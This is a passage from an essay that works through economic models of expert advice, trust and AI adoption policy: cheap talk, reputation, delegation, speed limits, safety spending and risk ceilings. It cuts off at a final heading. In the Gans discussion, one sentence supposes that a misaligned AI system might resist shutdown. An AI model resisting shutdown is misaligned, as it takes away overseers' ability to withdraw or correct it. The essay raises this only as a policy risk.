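Now suppose the public thinks there is a chance *q* that she is an alarmist, who would sound the alarm whatever the truth. An alarmist's alarm carries no information, so it leaves expected severity at 25.7. An honest expert sounds the alarm 24 percent of the time. After an alarm, expected severity is therefore

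[*q* × 25.7 + (1 − *q*) × 0.24 × 85.7] ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.24]

This equals 62.5 when *q* is about 0.13. If the public thinks the expert is more than about 13 percent likely to be an alarmist, the best response to an alarm is the moderate policy, not the strong one.

The threshold is so low because an alarmist sounds the alarm about four times as often as an honest expert, so an alarm is evidence of alarmism. Someone who thinks there is a 13 percent chance that an expert is an alarmist should raise that to 39 percent after hearing the expert sound the alarm. Incompetence does much less damage. The minister with the safety test could heed an expert who was probably an impostor, because impostors raised alarms no more often than real experts. If impostors had always raised the alarm, she could have acted on it only if the chance of an impostor was below about 21 percent.

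If the problem is catastrophic and the expert warns the public, a rise in their suspicion of her from 12 to 14 percent increases the loss from 70 to 205. This holds even if she is honest, because the calculation depends only on the public's opinion of her. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) describes a more general result by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin. They use the term "collapse of trust" for cases where an arbitrarily small fall in credibility causes a large drop in what an expert gains from advising.

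Suspecting an adviser of alarmism does not weaken her reassurances, because an alarmist never gives any. Another adviser might reassure people whatever the truth, perhaps because she owns shares in an AI company. Suspecting her of this does not weaken her warnings, and a warning is most persuasive from someone with a reason to stay quiet. But her reassurances stop justifying inaction once people think there is more than about a 14 percent chance that she would give them regardless of the truth.

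### Why distrust can last

People often have to judge an expert's credibility and the facts from the same evidence. A Bayesian judges both at once. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, suggest that people instead make a mistake called pre-screening: they first use the expert's reports to judge her credibility, and then use the same reports again, with the revised credibility, to judge what is true.

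In a simplified example, a danger is equally likely to be real or not. Two experts, A and B, are each equally likely to be credible, which means that 90 percent of their reports are correct, or to be guessing. A reports alarm three times and B reports calm three times. A Bayesian who hears all six reports, in any order, still sees a 50 percent chance that the danger is real and still trusts both experts equally.

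A pre-screener who hears A first raises A's credibility from 50 to 74 percent because A is consistent. She then uses this higher credibility to count the same three alarms again, and concludes that the danger is 95 percent likely to be real. A Bayesian would say 87 percent. When B's calm reports contradict her conclusion, she lowers B's credibility to 24 percent and largely ignores them, ending up 86 percent sure that the danger is real. A pre-screener who hears B first ends up only 14 percent sure. The two disagree about the danger and about whom to trust, even though they had the same prior and the same evidence.

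Cheng and Hsiaw predict that first impressions of experts will have lasting effects and that people who trust an expert too little will find it hard to correct this. More reports from that expert may deepen the distrust. In the example, a fourth calm report from B would lower B's credibility with the first listener to 12 percent. An expert whose first public warning looks wrong may therefore have trouble persuading people later, even with good evidence.

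### Cheap talk

An expert need not be an alarmist to want somewhat stronger action than the public does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an expert can convey by cheap talk, which is advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can check before the decision. In the simplest version of their model, severity *s* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the public chooses a strength of action *a*. The losses are

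- for the public: (*a* − *s*)²
- for the expert: (*a* − *s* − *b*)²

The public wants the action to match the severity *s*, and the expert wants it stronger by *b*. Everyone knows *b*, but only the expert knows *s*.

If the public believed any number the expert gave, she would report *s* + *b*. If the public subtracted *b* to correct for this, she would report *s* + 2*b*, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative. But she can credibly say which broad band the severity falls in. The public then chooses the midpoint of that band, and she does not exaggerate, because reporting the next band up would usually produce a stronger action than even she wants.

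For this to work, an expert who observes a severity exactly at a cut-off *t* must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Her preferred action, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the band below the cut-off has length *ℓ* and the band above it has length *L*, the halfway point is *t* + (*L* − *ℓ*)/4, so

*L* = *ℓ* + 4*b*

Each band is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* bands, the lengths add up to *N* times the shortest length plus 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must be 1. The shortest band has a positive length only if

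2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If *b* = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the expert can use at most three.

| Message | Severities it covers | Action the public takes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The public cannot distinguish between severities in the upper half of the range, so it responds to 0.5 and 0.95 with the same action, which is much too strong for the first and much too weak for the second. An expert who is known to favour action can give fairly precise reassurance, but her warnings are vague where the public most needs detail. If she instead wanted the action weaker by 1/20, the bands would be reversed, with cut-offs at 0.533 and 0.867, and her warnings would be more precise than her reassurance.

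The advice still helps the public, whose expected loss is 0.0159 with it and 0.0833 without it. But the expert is worse off for being able to shade the truth. The average action equals the average severity, as it would if she were honest, and her expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if she could commit to telling the truth.

The expert can convey less as her bias *b* grows. Once *b* reaches 1/12 she can send at most two distinct messages, and once it reaches 1/4 nothing she says can affect the action. Crawford and Sobel proved under more general assumptions that advice takes this banded form and that the public does better when the expert's preferences are closer to its own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the proof that such bands exist and gives a correct proof.

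The model also allows a worse outcome at any *b*, in which the public ignores everything the expert says. She then has no reason to make her messages informative, so the public is right to ignore them. Economists usually assume that people settle on the largest possible number of messages, because both sides prefer it. That assumption may be optimistic after a long period of mutual distrust. Economists have also tested how people play such games in the laboratory.

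### Experts who protect their reputations

An expert who wants exactly what the public wants may still care about looking competent. In *I Don't Know* (*American Political Science Review*, 2020), Backus and Little study why such experts seldom admit ignorance. In their example, a regulator asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful, and the existing research may or may not contain the answer. A competent scientist learns the answer if there is one and otherwise realises that the question is unanswerable, while an incompetent scientist learns nothing.

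The regulator makes the best decisions if all scientists who don't know the answer say so, because she can then choose a moderate restriction. If they guess instead, she takes bad advice from them and also discounts good advice from scientists who do know.

Checking later whether the answer was right does not solve this. Suppose that 60 percent of scientists are competent, 30 percent of questions are answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. If all uninformed scientists admitted that they didn't know, the regulator would think that a scientist who did so had a 51 percent chance of being competent. A correct guess would raise this to 100 percent. A wrong guess would leave it at 51 percent, because it would reveal only that the scientist was uninformed, and a competent scientist facing an unanswerable question guesses no better than an incompetent one. Guessing could therefore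 improve a scientist's reputation without putting it at risk.

Checking whether the question was answerable works better. If it was not, a scientist who claimed to know the answer is exposed, even if the guess happened to be right. A competent scientist who finds no answer in the research can safely say so. An incompetent one has to compare two gambles:

- admitting ignorance leaves her reputation at 60 percent if the question was unanswerable and reduces it to zero otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 60 = 42 percent;
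- guessing gives her a reputation of 100 percent if the question was answerable and zero otherwise, for an average of 30 percent.

She admits ignorance too. In general, if *p* is the share of questions that are answerable and *g* is the share of experts who are competent, all uninformed experts are honest when

*p* ≤ *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

This assumes that experts care at least slightly about the policy, so those who know the answer report it truthfully. With *g* = 0.6, the limit is 37.5 percent. If 60 percent of questions were answerable, incompetent scientists would guess nine times out of ten. Backus and Little show that making more questions answerable can worsen decisions, because it encourages guessing.

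This result is encouraging for dangers such as AI misalignment, where it may be decades before anyone learns whose estimate was right. A government can ask reviewers much sooner whether the evidence could support any confident estimate. But the remedy depends on reviewers being able to recognise an unanswerable question, and experts on a new technology may disagree about that as much as about the danger itself.

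Concern for their reputation can also make experts claim to know less than they do. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, compares a simple recommendation, "take the action", with a conditional one, "take the action if you observe this condition". Only a competent expert's condition predicts whether the action is right, and the expert is unsure whether she is competent. The public does not know which conditions matter, so it cannot blame her for leaving one out.

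Suppose that an expert has a 50 percent chance of being competent. The simple recommendation is right half the time, and its outcome reveals nothing about her competence. If she adds a good enough condition, her advice is right 70 percent of the time, but the public's probability that she is competent then rises to 64 percent if she is right and falls to 17 percent if she is wrong. If she keeps her job only when that probability is at least 50 percent, the conditional advice carries a 30 percent chance of dismissal. She will give the simple advice if keeping her job is worth more than two thirds as much to her as being right.

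Davies finds that an employer can get fuller advice by guaranteeing the expert's job or by making clear that the appointment will end whatever she advises, since both remove the risk to her career. He also describes work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts shade their reports towards what the listener already believes. In that model, an expert who privately fears a catastrophe that few others expect has a reason to sound less worried than she is.

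### Letting the expert decide

When the difficulty is a difference in preferences, the public may do better to hand over the decision. In the cheap-talk model, an expert who can choose the action sets it to *s* + *b*, and the public's loss is only *b*². The public can improve on this by imposing a cap of 1 − *b*, so that the expert chooses freely except at the highest severities. It could also appoint a neutral mediator, who hears the expert in private and recommends an action designed to encourage honesty. The formulas that Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, gather from earlier work give these expected losses, in thousandths:

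| Bias *b* | No advice | Cheap talk | Mediator | Expert decides | Expert decides, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.3 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 2.5 | **2.3** |
| 0.10 | 83.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 10.0 | **8.7** |
| 0.20 | 83.3 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 40.0 | **29.3** |
| 0.30 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 90.0 | **54.0** |

At a bias of 0.05, delegation removes most of the loss that remains under cheap talk, because a small constant error causes much less loss than not knowing where in the upper half the severity lies. At a bias of 0.30, the public would do better ignoring the expert than letting her choose any policy, but delegation is still worthwhile if her choice is capped.

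These figures assume that the public keeps its promise, which it will be tempted to break. If the expert chooses 0.60 and everyone knows that her bias is 0.05, the public can infer a severity of 0.55 and change the action to match. An expert who expects this will disguise her choice, and the interaction becomes cheap talk again.

In *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, Callander (2008) argues that the temptation is an artefact of how economists model expertise. In most models the expert knows one number that the layperson does not, so a single recommendation can reveal everything the expert knows. He calls such expertise "invertible". Real experts usually know more than this. For example, a patient who learns which drug a doctor recommends does not learn what every other drug would do.

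To see why this matters, suppose the public knows that the recommended policy will produce an outcome that is too strong by *b*. Moving the policy by a distance *d* would correct the outcome by *d* on average, but with a random error whose variance is *v* × *d*. This is a simple case of Brownian motion, the continuous random walk that Callander and Lambert (2016), in *Communication in a Complicated World*, also use to model expertise. The public's expected loss is

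(*b* − *d*)² + *v* × *d*

If *v* is at least 2*b* (0.1 when *b* = 1/20), the public does best to adopt the expert's recommendation unchanged. The expert can then recommend the policy she prefers, and the public accepts a small known bias to avoid a larger unknown error.

Callander concludes that legislatures can delegate only issues that are complex enough, which he considers consistent with anecdotal evidence. The severity of AI misalignment may well be complex enough. But the argument for delegation depends on knowing roughly how large the experts' bias is. The complexity that stops the public from correcting for a small bias also makes it hard to tell when the bias is large.

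### Checking the evidence and asking more people

The public needs to know much less about an expert's motives if it can check her evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom began this line of work in 1981. In these models, the public can learn from an expert's silence. Suppose an expert always wants as much action as possible and has a test result that she can hide but not fake. If the public took silence to mean an average severity of 0.5, she would show every result above 0.5. Silence would then imply a severity below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so she would also show every result above 0.25. The same reasoning applies at each lower threshold, so she ends up hiding nothing.

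An adviser can hide unfavorable results if the public thinks she might not have any, because her silence may mean only that she has nothing to report. If the public puts the chance of that at 50%, an adviser who always wants as much action as possible can hide any result below about 0.41. An adviser who always wants as little action as possible can hide any result above about 0.59, including the most alarming ones. Requiring the tests as well as the publication of results solves this problem. This matters particularly for AI developers, who see their own systems' results before anyone else does.

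Consulting several advisers helps if they do not share a motive. Suppose the public thinks each of two experts has a 25 percent chance of being an alarmist. One alarm raises expected severity to 50.8, too low to justify the strong policy. If the experts' motives are unrelated, two alarms raise it to 89.3, which is high enough. But if either both experts are alarmists or neither is, perhaps because they work for the same campaign group, two alarms raise it only to 58.7, and the moderate policy remains best. A government that wants the public to believe its warnings should therefore look for advisers with different employers and politics, as well as different methods.

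Rival advisers also let a layperson make more use of what little she knows. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge hears from an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, without knowing which is which. She has a rough signal of her own and chooses between the speakers after hearing both. A speaker's credibility therefore depends on how his message compares with his rival's. It helps the judge that one of the two is certain to be an expert, whereas a minister choosing between two advisers on a new danger can't be sure that either is.

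### When a public study should not reveal everything

Governments often commission public studies before they consult their advisers. Jain and Roy show that such a study can change how honestly an adviser speaks, even if it contains nothing about the adviser's subject. Their examples are a company's regional manager and a government spending agency. Both want a larger expansion than their superiors do, and the gap is wider when the economic outlook is good, so a favourable forecast makes their advice less credible.

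The same could happen with a safety agency that knows how severe a danger is. Suppose it wants action stronger than the government does by 0.10 if the economy will be weak and by 0.20 if it will be strong, and the two are equally likely. Before any forecast, the expected bias is 0.15. A forecast cannot change the average bias, but it can replace 0.15 with 0.10 half the time and 0.20 the other half. Leaving aside the forecast's direct usefulness, the government's expected losses in thousandths are:

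| Arrangement | No forecast | Forecast published in full |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | **43.3** | 45.8 |
| Mediator | 42.5 | **41.7** |
| Agency decides, with a cap | **18.0** | 19.0 |

Publishing the forecast helps only if there is a mediator. Under cheap talk, the agency can send two messages regardless of the forecast, and the harm from its bias grows faster than the bias, so a bias that varies does more harm on average than a constant bias of the same average size.

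Full publication can help under cheap talk if some forecasts would remove the conflict. If the bias were either 0 or 0.30, with the same average of 0.15, the expected loss would fall from 43.3 to 41.7, because an agency with no bias can report the exact severity. Jain and Roy find that news that removes the conflict is the most valuable kind under cheap talk. When the agency decides under a cap, it is most valuable to learn that the conflict is large, since the government then knows when to take away the agency's discretion.

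Under cheap talk, the best study often provides some information but not all of it. In the main example, a full forecast would let the manager distinguish five levels of local conditions after weak news and none after strong news. A deliberately blurred forecast lets the manager distinguish four levels after one report and two after the other, and reduces the expected loss by about 6 percent compared with full publication. In calculations covering a wide range of cases, some blurring was best in about 38 percent of them.

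These gains are small compared with the gain from changing who decides. In the same example, committing to a capped rule reduces the expected loss by about 72 percent relative to the best study under cheap talk, and the government then has no reason to publish a forecast. A government that cannot commit this way should probably focus on verifying evidence before fine-tuning what it publishes.

Jain and Roy show that the government can blur the data it publishes into broad categories and still act on the detailed data itself, because the adviser's incentives depend on what is public. It must fix the categories before it sees the data, or people will suspect that it chose them to suit the result. Their model leaves out how this secrecy affects the public's trust.

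## Models of how fast to let AI advance while its danger is unknown

In the running example, the government learned how severe misalignment was by waiting, regardless of what anyone did in the meantime. But with AI, researchers may find some dangers by studying a system before its release, while others may appear only once millions of people use it. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, mainly because they made different assumptions about how people learn about its dangers. Others have put numbers into such models to estimate how much to spend on safety and how long a delay safety would require.

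### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good in any sector still using it, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of starting each year. A year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that none is coming, and this evidence is equally strong however many sectors have switched.

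A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*D* − 1) × *N* ÷ (*ρ* − *g*₁)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at rates *g*₁ and *g*₀. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*. *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it starts if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the present value, at discount rate *ρ*, of what a sector that cannot switch back loses.

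As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and *N*'s advantage over *O* grows, so adoption should be gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. All of the planner's caution in the model comes from the chance of being unable to switch back, since the planner is not averse to risk.

Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. If the discount rate is 4 percent and the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, damage that starts at one unit a year has a present value of 71 units. If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the present value is 500 units. The loss from postponing the benefits for a few years is small by comparison.

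Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, the expected wait for it is 20 years, and half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times output, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Their condition also gives dates for the growth rates in between:

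| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors switch | All sectors have switched |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | year 18 | year 43 |
| 3.0% | year 13 | year 41 |
| 3.5% | year 10 | year 46 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 59 |

Most of the slowdown appears when growth is very close to the discount rate. At lower growth rates, faster growth brings the first adoption forward and hardly changes the date of full adoption. The wait before anyone switches is long because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one. The direction of the result is more useful than the dates.

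Without regulation, companies would switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this if the government knew the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors cannot change the order in which they switch, and that order may be wrong. Disinformation, for example, could harm democracy while making money for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some temporary ban on the most harmful uses is always better than no regulation.

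### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) changes the assumption about learning. Its model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, and if AI is harmful it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance that people find out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. People can therefore learn about the harm only if there is some adoption, and full adoption shows for certain whether AI is harmful.

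Suppose that the benefit is 1, the damage is 5 and the two periods matter equally. Without any learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm *μ* is below 20 percent. If people can give AI up again, the planner can adopt it fully and withdraw it if harm appears. The expected value of doing so is

(*b* − *μd*) + (1 − *μ*) × *b*

which is positive as long as *μ* is below 33 percent. Between 20 and 33 percent the planner expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss as the price of finding out.

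If people can't give AI up again, some of the harm continues after they discover it. The best share to adopt at first is then

½ + (*b* − *μd*) ÷ [2*μ* × (*d* − *b*)]

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and adopting is better than staying out altogether. The planner adopts everything at first if *μ* is below about 11 percent and nothing if it is above about 23 percent.

For comparison, Gans includes what he calls lab learning, in which researchers discover a harm with some fixed probability whether or not anyone has adopted AI. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in his two-period setting. With a probability of one half, the best levels of adoption in the first period are:

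| | 15% chance of harm, reversible | 15%, irreversible | 22%, reversible | 22%, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Lab learning | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by doing | 100% | 71% | 100% | 44% |

Lab learning never speeds up adoption, and when adoption is permanent, it gives an optimistic planner a reason to wait for the results. Learning by doing makes a pessimistic planner adopt sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. When adoption is permanent, learning by doing moves both planners towards a partial rollout, which slows the optimist and speeds up the pessimist.

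Both papers treat irreversible harm as a reason for caution. They disagree about whether evidence of harm accumulates as time passes or as AI is used. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might in practice speed up learning, increase the risk, or both.

Neither assumption fits every danger from AI. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a system behaves in use as it did in the test, as many medicines and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Tests of AI in schools may detect cheating but miss new ways of learning that develop later.

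Learning by doing is much less attractive when the first clear sign of danger may itself be a catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. If the damage in the example were 400 instead of 5, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall from 33 percent to 0.5 percent, even with reversible adoption. A short trial before a long period of use would be easier to justify, with the limit rising to about 5 percent if the second period mattered 20 times as much as the first. These figures assume that the planner can withdraw the technology afterwards, which may not be possible with a misaligned system that resists shutdown.

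Spending on ways to limit harm also affects the two kinds of learning differently. A government with good defences against cyberattacks loses less when it discovers a harm through use, but it also gains less from discovering the harm early. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, better defences weaken the case for adopting AI early in order to learn. When learning happens in the lab and adoption is permanent, they reduce the need to wait.

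### When the company knows more than the regulator

These models assume that everyone sees the same evidence, but AI companies see their own test results first. They may also gain more from success than they lose from a disaster. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate such a company when people can learn both by waiting and by doing.

The technology is either beneficial or dangerous. In each period the company chooses how far to scale it up, and cannot scale it back down later. The company always knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know what else the company knows or how it will learn more. The regulator also doesn't know exactly what the company wants. If society's payoff is *v*, the company's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing function that curves upwards. Such a company gives more weight to large gains, or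 less weight to losses, than society does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. That level becomes a cap, which changes as the regulator learns. The company pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it.

Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know and all preferences of the kind described. This is a form of maximin, but the regulator applies it only to what the company knows and wants, and still uses ordinary probabilities for the danger.

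The first part of the proof shows that no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator's own best plan would, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The second, harder part shows that the speed limit always achieves this much. If the company scales up to the cap every time, society gets exactly what the regulator planned. The remaining case is that the company chooses to go slower.

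Suppose that each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 3 if it is dangerous, and that the company counts only half of the loss. Society wants to stop once the probability of danger passes 25 percent, and the company once it passes 40 percent. If the company holds back, its evidence must put the probability of danger above 40 percent, and society would have wanted to stop sooner on the same evidence. At a probability of 50 percent, for example, forgoing one unit of scale benefits the company by 0.25 and society by 1.

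The company may also go slowly because it expects to learn more soon and wants to keep its options open. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore had to compare whole future paths as well as single decisions. They prove that society gains at least as much as the company does from starting at a lower level, after adjusting for the units in which the company measures its payoff, so a company that chooses to go slower than the cap does not harm society on average.

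The cap doesn't make the company share what it knows. If private tests indicate a 30 percent danger, the company in the example still scales up to the cap, although society would want it to stop. The theorem guarantees only that society does as well on average as it would if the regulator were in charge.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its rule. A company that expects the rule to change might, for instance, stop early in the hope of more lenient treatment. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best worst case, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. The others must have the same cap and let the company reach it without a net penalty. Some of them reward the company for scaling up, and the regulator would later want to cancel those rewards because without them the company is more likely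 to stop when it gets bad news.

A tax alone gives no such protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) had already studied a simpler model without learning by waiting. They found that when there is no firm limit, the most harmful kind of learning is what they call weak optimism. As time passes without a disaster, the company becomes slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough for society to want it to, so a little learning can be worse than none. In the example, the company would keep scaling up while its estimate of the danger stayed between 25 and 40 percent.

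In their later paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo think that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. That may be right, but the absence of harm so far produces weak optimism when any harm would be sudden and extreme.

The theorems also depend on the company being less cautious than society. A company that worried too much about its reputation might hold back a useful technology, and a cap would not fix that. The model assumes one company and perfect enforcement, and the regulator still needs a prior for the danger to set the cap.

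### How much to spend on reducing the danger

A slower pace may also give people time to make AI safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit keeps its properties if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but they do not estimate how effective safety work would be. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on reducing the chance of extinction.

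People in his model give up some consumption now to improve their chance of being alive later. They spend the right amount when the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would be in consumption:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries cautious round numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a value of remaining life equal to 180 years of consumption, which corresponds to the $10 million value that US agencies commonly use. Their product is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of income on reducing the risk.

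In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. It assumes that without any spending, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to about 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

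These are huge sums, but Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't argue that this was the right amount. His calculation gives no weight to future generations, and including them would raise the sums.

Jones also drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, with the initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best spending level averaged above 8 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in most cases. Spending was not worthwhile when the risk was low and safety work was ineffective. Under his equation, with the other inputs unchanged, the best spending is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent.

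Effectiveness matters in a less obvious way. Keeping the initial risk at 1 percent, the equation gives:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

If safety work achieves very little, people should spend nothing on it. If it is very effective, they can remove most of the removable risk for little money. They should spend the most when it is moderately effective. Someone who thinks safety research is going badly might therefore reasonably want either much more spending or none. Jones chose the baseline value of 50 percent for illustration and has no direct evidence for it.

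A government could accept his spending figure and still conclude that it should not allow transformative AI yet. In his baseline, even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5 percent, above the 0.28 percent limit for allowing the technology in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The comparison is rough because the two models make different assumptions about growth and discounting.

### Promising both safety and speed

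In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed ways to slow the leading US AI companies. One proposal would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at perhaps 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors. Others were a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and a rule that companies use only older models for AI research. The group also warned against losing the lead to a rival, which it thought would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing down could gain a year or two for safety work.

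Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns these ideas into two promises, a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each stage of development, and asks when a regulator can keep both. In the earlier models people were unsure how dangerous the technology was, whereas Gan takes the danger as given and assumes that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

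His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. He measures danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

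*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* rises by about 0.69. What the lab learns from one model still protects it against later, stronger models.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months even with all the lab's computing power on safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months in total, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows a delay of 12.

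The lab has enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only *a* times as productive, the lab needs at least 17.2 ÷ *a* months. That is 69 months when *a* is one quarter, and more than 30 months whenever *a* is below 0.57. Because the time required grows without limit as *a* approaches zero, a regulator cannot guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline without first ruling out very low values of *a*. Pausing or changing the order of research does not help, because the lab must still produce the same amount of knowledge before it can run the final model.

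This calculation shows only when the promises are impossible to keep, because a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would never develop anything. Gan also gives a plan that works, in which the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples by the end of that year. The lab can then follow its original development schedule a year late, using one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety research.

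The plan keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because each advance to a stronger model adds danger, and to a small extent because development uses some computing power. If the regulator can rule out values below 0.57 but not all values below 0.69, the model does not show whether any plan would work.

With *a* at 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan compares with 75 percent at full speed. But the 75 percent figure assumes that *a* is 1. Full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive, so the plan reduces risk by more than the comparison suggests.

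Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until month 30. The five-year figure is low because most of the value comes later, when the models are better and the lab has much more computing power. The two-year figure is probably more relevant to a company that would have to survive those 30 months on its revenue.

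### Ceilings, fixed rules and when to pause

A ceiling on the monthly hazard still allows a large risk to build up over time. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance is far lower under Gan's plan because the hazard is well below the ceiling for most of that time.

If safety research is unproductive, a ceiling can increase the total risk, because slowing down makes the lab run dangerous models for longer. Gan simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. When research is half as productive as he assumes, the delay is 25 months and the risk rises by 6.6 percentage points. Here he keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent however productive the research is. If less productive research also makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent, but the delay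 is almost 33 months. In both cases, the lab misses the deadline by more than a year.

By contrast, rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power produce a predictable delay, but their effect on risk depends on how productive safety research is. In one of Gan's examples, a lab gives 25 percent of its computing power to safety research and about 8 percent to making models more capable. The delay is 12 months regardless of what the research achieves. Risk falls by 59 points if the research is as productive as he assumes, but rises by 5 points if it achieves nothing.

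A pause can lower the risk slightly even when safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab afterwards spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points for this reason alone. This assumes that developing a stronger model quickly is no more dangerous than developing it slowly. People who fear a sudden leap in abilities after a pause reject that assumption.

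In Gan's model, the best time to pause also depends on the disagreement about how people learn. If today's models are good enough for safety research, the lab should pause at once. A one-year pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause lowers it further. The best time to pause is instead after about nine months if better models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn from early models does not apply to later ones. Waiting then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, and the lab might exceed the ceiling before the pause begins.

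### Where the numbers come from

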